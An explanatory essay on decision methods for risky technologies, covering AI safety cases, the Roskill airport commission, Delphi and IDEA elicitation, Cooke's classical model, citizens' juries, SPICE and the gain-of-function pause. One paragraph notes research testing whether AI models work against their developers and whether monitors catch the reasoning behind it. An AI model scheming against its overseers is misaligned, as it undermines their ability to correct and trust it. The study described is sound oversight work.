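### Safety cases

A panel weighs the evidence on both sides, whereas a *safety case* puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where accidents kill people, such as offshore oil, where Britain required them after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough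 to develop or deploy.

The developer begins with a main claim, divides it into sub-claims that together would establish it, and gives evidence for each. It also records the known objections. The companion company's main claim might be that it can offer the new model to adults without unacceptable harm to their lives:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Known objection |
|---|---|---|
| The model responds well to users in crisis | Graded tests of whole conversations | Simulated users may not behave like real ones |
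| It withholds dangerous instructions | Attacks by expert testers | Testers try only the attacks they think of |
| Users can still make their own choices after two years | None | The company built the model to change habits |
| The company can withdraw the model safely | A written plan that nobody has tried | Some users may depend on it by then |

A safety case makes the missing evidence on autonomy hard to overlook, because the main claim follows only if all the sub-claims hold. The company can't reach its conclusion without addressing autonomy. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, where a small diamond under a claim means nobody has supported it yet.

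But the company chooses the main claim. If it claims only that the model won't give dangerous instructions, the row on autonomy disappears and the case looks complete without it. Metric selection bias can then return through the company's choice of which claims to defend.

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 show how much this choice matters. OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. The documents cover how the company trains a model to behave, confines it, and monitors it. These are good subjects for a case about training, but they don't include whether people want the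 finished model.

The procedure makes objections harder to ignore. According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the group that wrote the case must write a dissent that looks for flaws in it and independently estimates the risk. The training team must reply, and then senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Each of them can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, the company must be ready to pause all affected training immediately. However, everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, and doubts that even the full list of practices would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

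Apollo's work at OpenAI illustrates the sub-claims. Its team will examine whether models were rewarded during training for working against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Outsiders can look for evidence against each of these claims more easily than against a general statement that a model is safe.

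A safety case can also be a formality. In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and had not told their customer. Anyone who read the documents carefully could have found these gaps.

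David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, said when he resigned that the company wasn't taking enough care as it rushed from one launch to the next (The Business Times, *‘Time for trial and error is over’*). A team with too little time may write a safety case to get approval rather than to find out whether the system is safe.

### The airport that planners priced

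A more basic objection to several of these methods is that an invented number can mislead people more than a blank. Critics of cost-benefit analysis often illustrate this objection with the Roskill Commission, which the British government appointed in February 1968 to choose a site for London's third airport. The commission had to consider noise, amenity, farmland, defence and cost, among other things, according to the National Archives' *Board of Trade* catalogue.

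The commission's researchers put a price on nearly everything. They priced aircraft noise by how much it lowered house values, as Boyle (2015) describes. But a house's price is what a buyer would pay, and a family that has lived there for decades may value it far more. In a survey of householders, about 8% said that no price would persuade them to move. The researchers couldn't add an infinite sum to the others, so they counted these refusals as finite costs.

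The team also had to decide how to value a Norman church at Stewkley, which would have to be demolished for a runway at Cublington, in Buckinghamshire. According to Boyle, someone on the team jokingly suggested using its fire insurance value, and the story reached the press. That value is roughly the cost of replacing the building, which leaves out the reason people minded losing it.

Cublington came out cheapest. Foulness, on the Essex coast, would have cost over £100 million more, mostly because passengers would take longer to get there. The commission recommended Cublington, although it called the noise and the loss of the church "harsh sacrifices" in its conclusions, quoted in Rainham History's *Diary of third London airport at Foulness*. One of its members, the planner Colin Buchanan, dissented, saying any inland site would be an environmental disaster. In April 1971 Edward Heath's government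 chose Foulness instead, and in July 1974 a Labour government abandoned that plan too, as Needham records.

Critics objected to the prices and to adding them up. In Hansard's *HL Deb 22 February 1971 vol 315 cc848-918* (1971), a peer recalled that a regional planner had told the commission that cost-benefit analysis wasn't yet developed enough for a decision on this scale. The economist E. J. Mishan argued that adding everything up hid who gained and who lost, since most of the people who would save time getting to a flight would not live under the flight paths.

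A defender of the commission can reply that the absurd figure for the church made almost no difference. Travel time decided the ranking, and the church would have needed a value of over £100 million to change it. This is a useful break-even analysis. Anyone who preferred Foulness had to believe that the villages, countryside and quiet around Cublington were worth at least that much more than the commission had allowed. The government in effect decided that they were. Without the calculation, ministers would have made the same choice with less idea of what it cost. In Hansard's *HL Deb 23 February 1971 vol 315 cc928-56* (1971), even a peer who disagreed with the commission's conclusions praised its report for setting out the problems "with great clarity".

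Leaving the church out would have valued it at zero, which isn't neutral either. The researchers' mistake was adding a guess to well-supported figures in a single total, so that readers couldn't tell them apart. They could have totaled what they knew how to price and listed the church, the countryside and the people who refused to move beside it. Regulators do much the same in a break-even analysis, as do medical panels in a GRADE table. Multi-criteria analysis is more open to this objection to mixing guesses with evidence, because it scores everything. An analyst who uses it should at least give a range for each guess and show whether the top-ranked option changes within that range.

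### Whether the methods change decisions

Ministers overruled Roskill, and the British government didn't reclassify drugs to match Nutt's ranking, but governments have accepted other recommendations that came from such methods. In 2006 an official British committee used multi-criteria analysis to compare ways of dealing with radioactive waste and recommended burying it deep underground, and the government agreed. The committee had also compared the options by discussion, without the scores, and reached the same answer, so the formal analysis may have made the recommendation easier to defend without changing it.

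The evidence on regulation is similarly modest. The economists Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock reviewed it in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (2008) and found little sign that economic analysis had a large general effect, although it had improved some individual rules. Stronger evidence is hard to get because nobody knows what an agency would have decided without the analysis.

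GRADE tables have been tried more widely. DECIDE's *Evidence to Decision (EtD) framework* lists a report on their use by 15 international guideline panels. Specialists who had worked with the panels were mostly positive and said the tables helped structure complicated discussions. The specialists weren't neutral, and the report didn't compare these panels with any that decided without a table, so it shows that people can use the method but not that it improves their decisions.

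For AI, the evidence so far is one company's account of its own practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and stricter evidence requirements during training, and that these slow its releases. It doesn't separate the effect of the safety cases from that of the other requirements. A published list of training runs that leaders vetoed or changed because of a dissent would be much better evidence.

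## Structured judgement by experts and by the public

Break-even analyses, GRADE tables and safety cases all depend on people's judgements, and experts tend to be inconsistent when they are simply asked for their opinion. *Structured expert judgement* is a fixed procedure for collecting, testing and combining experts' estimates, so that outsiders can check how a panel reached its answer. Governments and researchers also have procedures for collecting considered judgements from the public, mostly for questions about values.

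### The Delphi method

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at RAND in the 1950s. In an early experiment, they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. A coordinator sends every expert the same questions.
2. The experts answer separately and give their reasons.
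3. The coordinator sends back a summary of the answers and reasons without names.
4. The experts revise their answers, and the process repeats for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the core principles of the Delphi method as iterative rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful member to sway the others and lets people change their minds without embarrassment.

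In the bombing experiment, the first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000, but by the end the highest was only about twice the lowest. Agreement doesn't show that a panel is right. The experts may have learned from each other's reasons, or they may just have moved toward the middle to match everyone else.

### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a newer version of Delphi in which experts also talk to each other. As Hemming describes it in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, organisers recruit a diverse group, and each expert investigates the problem alone and gives a private first estimate. The experts then see how their estimates compare and discuss them with a facilitator. Each expert gives a second private estimate, and an analyst combines the second estimates. The discussion lets experts share evidence and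 notice when they have understood a question differently, but they don't have to agree.

For each quantity, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses this format because it reduces overconfidence. Suppose an expert predicts between 20 and 60 serious cyberattacks on hospitals next year, with a best guess of 30 and 60% confidence in the range. To compare this with other experts' ranges, the analyst can widen it to 90% confidence by multiplying the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives a range of 15 to 75.

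*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* tested the method on 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The researchers randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups, collected their estimates remotely, and later compared them with the outcomes. The groups' combined estimates were almost always better than those of individuals, and the second round improved both. Working remotely also saves money. Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) points out that conservation projects can rarely afford face-to-face meetings or a trained facilitator.

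### How Cooke's classical model weights experts

Analysts who use IDEA often give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke developed the *classical model*, which instead gives more weight to experts who do well on a test of *seed questions* from their own field. The analyst knows the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For example, Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, suggest that a panel on Salmonella could get seed questions from unpublished reports of past outbreaks.

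For each question, an expert estimates three numbers: a value the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a value it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers will fall in these ranges, from lowest to highest.

The *calibration score* shows how well the results fit this pattern. If $M$ is the number of seed questions, $s_k$ is the share of true answers in range $k$, and $p_k$ is the expected share, the analyst calculates

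$$r = 2M\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

The score is the probability that an expert whose stated percentages were correct would get an $r$ at least this large by chance. The analyst looks up this probability in a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is only a rough approximation for ten questions.

An expert could calibrate well by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also calculates an *information score*. For one question, this is

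$$I = \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{u_k}$$

where $u_k$ is the fraction of the whole scale that range $k$ covers. The score is higher when the expert concentrates probability in a small part of the scale, and the analyst averages it over all the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information. Experts whose calibration is below a cutoff get no weight.

Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions about percentages, and the answers in the fourth column are typical of them:

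| Expert | True answers in the four ranges | Calibration | Typical answer | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 30, 50, 70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 50% |
| Ben | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 40, 50, 60 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 50% |
| Cara | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 45, 50, 55 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0% |

For Ana, $r$ is $20 \times (0.2\ln 2 + 0.8\ln(0.4/0.45)) \approx 0.89$, and a perfectly calibrated expert would get a higher $r$ 83% of the time. This is the best possible calibration score with ten questions, because the number of true answers in each range must be a whole number. Her information score is $0.1\ln(0.05/0.3) + 0.9\ln(0.45/0.2) \approx 0.55$.

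Cara sounds the most certain, but six of the ten true answers fell outside her ranges, which should have held nine. She gets no weight with a cutoff of 0.05 and would get less than 1% without one. Ben's calibration score (0.39) is less than half of Ana's (0.83), but his ranges are half as wide, so their weights are almost equal. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into a difference like this between calibration scores, which here comes from two true answers falling below Ben's median instead of above it.

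The analyst then mixes the experts' probability distributions for the real question in proportion to their weights. Averaging their percentiles instead can produce a range that all the experts consider very unlikely. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example in which one expert is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6.

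### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

Most experts do badly on the calibration test. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) examined 516 experts in 49 studies, on subjects from volcanoes to airport safety. Only 133 experts passed at the usual 5% level, although most studies included at least one who did.

To test whether weighting helps, researchers set the weights using some seed questions and check the combined forecast on the others. With ten questions, they can set the weights on eight, check the forecast on the other two, and repeat this for all 45 possible pairs. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) found that performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. With 16 more studies, the count rose to 42 of 49.

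The improvement came from narrower ranges. The performance-weighted forecasts had an average calibration score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. An analyst who wants a precise estimate has good reason to use performance weights, but one who is mainly worried about outcomes falling outside the range might reasonably prefer equal weights, which tend to give wider ranges.

Earlier checks had mixed results. In 2008 Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, found that performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Two other researchers found a significant advantage in one set of studies but not in a larger one. These checks removed one seed question at a time. Colson and Cooke reply that this is unfair to performance weights, because removing a question that an expert answered well lowers that expert's weight just before the test on that question.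 The reply is sound, but Cooke co-wrote the most favourable studies, and those studies test the weights only on seed questions. Researchers rarely learn the answer to the question they convened the panel for.

Asking experts for ranges instead of single numbers can help even when all experts are weighted equally. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their combined distributions was close to the true figure of 200. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) reports that single-number forecasts appear to include enough huge errors that their average may not settle on a stable value, even with a larger panel.

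### Experts' estimates of AI risk

SaferAI, a French research organisation, has used IDEA to estimate how much AI helps cybercriminals. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) presents models of nine kinds of attack. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. If AI raised each factor by 50%, expected damage would be about five times as high, since $1.5^4 \approx 5.1$. Errors in the four estimates can multiply in the same way.

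The human panel worked on one model, which covered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts estimated each factor assuming that an AI system could solve a particular benchmark task, then did the same for harder tasks. A round could require 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons.

The experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than about probabilities, and this disagreement grew as the tasks got harder. One expert estimated that AI would reduce a factor to a third of its level without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every task. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8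 for another, but this check compares the experts only with each other, so it doesn't show how accurate they were.

Murray and colleagues also tried language models as simulated experts, which provided the figures for the other scenarios. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Current AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine risk models. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, but think publishing them helps experts see where they disagree.

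Nobody knows whether these estimates are right, but some forecasts by panels of the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation, can already be checked against events. In a study published in July 2025, the institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills over 100,000 people at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and fell back to 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted certain safeguards. Most of the experts expected AI to match such a team after 2030, but tests showed that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

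An earlier tournament by the institute, in 2022, had a similar result. On average, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Two companies' systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

These misses are evidence that the panels underestimated AI's progress, but not that they underestimated its danger. The experts could be wrong about when AI matches virologists and still be right about the consequences. Near-term forecasts like these would make good seed questions for future panels, but they may not settle the biggest disagreements, because the institute found no clear link between how accurately participants predicted events in the next few years and how dangerous they thought AI would be by 2100.

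### How a citizens' jury works

Analysts can use seed questions to find out who is good at estimating how many people police will wrongly arrest because of a face-recognition system, but not who is right about how many wrongful arrests are acceptable, because that question has no answer to check. Giving the best-calibrated experts more say on it would treat knowledge of facts as a right to decide for others.

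A *citizens' jury* is a small group of ordinary people who hear evidence on a public question and give a considered answer. The American political scientist Ned Crosby developed the method in the 1970s. Larger versions go by names such as citizens' assembly. The details vary, but organisers usually follow four steps:

1. **Selection.** They invite people at random and choose among the volunteers so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and so on. They usually pay jurors, so that people on low incomes can attend.
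2. **Evidence.** Witnesses with different views give evidence and answer the jurors' questions. An oversight group often checks that the material is balanced.
3. **Deliberation.** Jurors discuss the question over several days, often in small groups with a facilitator who makes sure that everyone can speak.
4. **Output.** They vote or write recommendations, and give their reasons.

An opinion poll records what people think now, whereas a jury can show what they think once they have heard the arguments. But a jury is a poor way to measure how many people hold an opinion, and the jurors' reasons are often more useful than their vote. If 12 of 18 jurors vote yes, for example, support among everyone who might have gone through the same process could be anywhere from about 40% to 85%.

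### What two juries said about explaining AI decisions

In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (Britain's data-protection regulator) and health researchers in Manchester ran two juries on AI, one in Coventry and one in Manchester. Each had 18 members and lasted five days. The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, choosing job applicants, and deciding whether offenders should go on a rehabilitation programme instead of to court. For each use, they weighed a system's accuracy against its ability to explain its decisions.

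The jurors generally preferred accuracy for the two medical uses, but for jobs and criminal justice they thought explanations mattered at least as much, partly because people need to know the reason for a decision to challenge it or do better next time. It would therefore be a mistake to give "explainability" the same weight in every evaluation suite.

The Information Commissioner's Office used the juries' findings in guidance it published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. The guidance advises organisations to fit their explanations to the setting and to the people affected. The juries therefore influenced guidance but not law. The organisers had asked the jurors only how to balance explanation and accuracy, and not whether a computer should choose between job applicants at all.

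### A balloon that never flew

In 2011, British research councils had to decide whether research they were funding should proceed. The project, SPICE, studied cooling the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. The researchers wanted to test the equipment by pumping water up a one-kilometre hose to a balloon above a disused airfield in Norfolk. The water would not have affected the climate.

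The councils made the test conditional on a *stage gate*, a point where a project must meet set criteria before it can continue. An independent panel applied five criteria:

| Criterion | The panel's first judgement |
|---|---|
| The test is safe and its main risks are acceptable | Met |
| It complies with regulations | Met |
| The team has explained the project's nature and purpose clearly | More work needed |
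| The team has described future uses and effects and planned to review them | More work needed |
| There are ways to find out what the public and other interested parties think | More work needed |

A conventional safety review would have approved the balloon test. The other three criteria covered what the test might lead to, and the councils postponed it in September 2011. Campaign groups had meanwhile called for it to be cancelled.

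Other researchers held workshops in which members of the public discussed the SPICE project at length. Almost all the participants were willing to let the engineering test go ahead, but very few were fully comfortable with using the technology on the climate. A yes-or-no poll about SPICE would have made this difference harder to see.

In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, announced that the team had cancelled the test. He cited the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application by two people connected with the project, which raised concerns about conflicts of interest. The delay had given people time to notice a problem that no safety test would have found, although there was no veto from the panel or rejection by the public. The project's laboratory and computer work continued.

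British policy later became more favourable to such experiments. In May 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government funding body, announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including five possible outdoor experiments. The agency required consultation with local communities before any outdoor experiment and set up an independent oversight committee, so some of the questions from the SPICE gate are now conditions of funding.

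### The pause on gain-of-function research

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for certain *gain-of-function* experiments, which might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more deadly or easier to spread. Supporters said the work could help prepare for pandemics, and critics feared it could cause one. The pause affected 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later let ten of them resume.

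Two expert estimates of the danger differed by a factor of more than three million. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who did this research, calculated that his own laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

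The NIH commissioned two studies to inform the decision. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting company, wrote a risk and benefit analysis of over 1,000 pages. It had too little data on laboratory accidents to calculate absolute risks reliably, so it mostly compared modified viruses with natural ones. It found that only some kinds of modification would add much to the risk of a pandemic, which helped narrow the argument to a small part of the research. It assessed most of the benefits qualitatively.

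Michael Selgelid, a philosopher at Monash University, wrote the ethical analysis. He proposed eight principles for judging a study, which consider, among other things, whether its benefits are in proportion to its risks, whether people can manage those risks, whether the benefits and burdens fall fairly, and whether the decision is democratic. He treated acceptability as a matter of degree, so a study becomes harder to justify the further it falls short of the principles. The principles can't produce a number, but they cover questions that Gryphon's figures left open, such as whether people in countries that gain little from the research should share its risks.

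A federal advisory board used both studies. In May 2016 it recommended extra review for a small class of experiments and said that the government should not fund research whose potential benefits don't justify its risks. The White House issued guidance in January 2017. In December the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review process that required projects to be ethically justifiable, among other things, and the NIH ended the pause.

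In practice, the department's reviewers examined only a handful of projects in the following years, and critics complained that the department kept the reviewers' names secret. The White House published a broader policy in 2024, to take effect in May 2025. Just before that date, President Trump ordered a new halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and a replacement policy within 120 days. That deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy, and the United States was still debating which experiments to allow more than a decade after the first pause.

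### Panels can be biased, slow and easy to ignore

Whoever chooses a panel can influence its answer. Only nine of the 43 experts SaferAI invited took part, and they may have differed from those who declined. Jurors also volunteer, so a jury can match the population's age and education and still over-represent people who enjoy meetings. Organisers can't remove this problem, but they can check how much it matters. The two British juries on AI heard the same evidence separately, so their conclusions could be compared. With Cooke's model, an analyst can recalculate the result leaving out one expert at a time. When Hanea and Nane did this for a study of ice sheets, removing an expert who had no weight lowered the panel's calibration from 0.7 to 0.3, because that expert's answers had helped to set the range of possible values.

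Sponsors have influence too, especially through the question they ask. The NIH paid for much of the research whose risks it commissioned others to study. An AI company could ask a jury which safeguards a companion chatbot needs and never ask whether it should sell one. To limit this influence, sponsors can let an independent group write the question and choose the witnesses, and they can publish any dissent. Sponsorship doesn't always lead to a convenient answer, though. The SPICE panel delayed a project that its own sponsors were funding.

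Delay is a drawback of these methods. SaferAI reports that the kind of study it runs takes experts weeks or months, and developers release new models faster than that. The gain-of-function pause lasted three years and held up some work that was probably safe. But a jury on companion chatbots could consider the whole class of products once, before a company builds the next one, because the jury's view of users' autonomy is unlikely to change with each release. Experts could then update the factual estimates more often.

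Governments and companies can also ignore what a panel recommends. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron of France promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them. An advisory body can still have a large effect, though. In 2017 Ireland's Citizens' Assembly recommended relaxing the country's near-total ban on abortion. Parliament then called a referendum, and 66% voted to remove the ban from the constitution.

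Making juries' decisions binding would create a different problem, because voters can't remove a jury that chooses badly. A more modest rule would require whoever receives the recommendations to answer each one publicly by a fixed date, with reasons for any they reject. A developer could commit to this while keeping the final decision, and outsiders could easily check whether it had done so.
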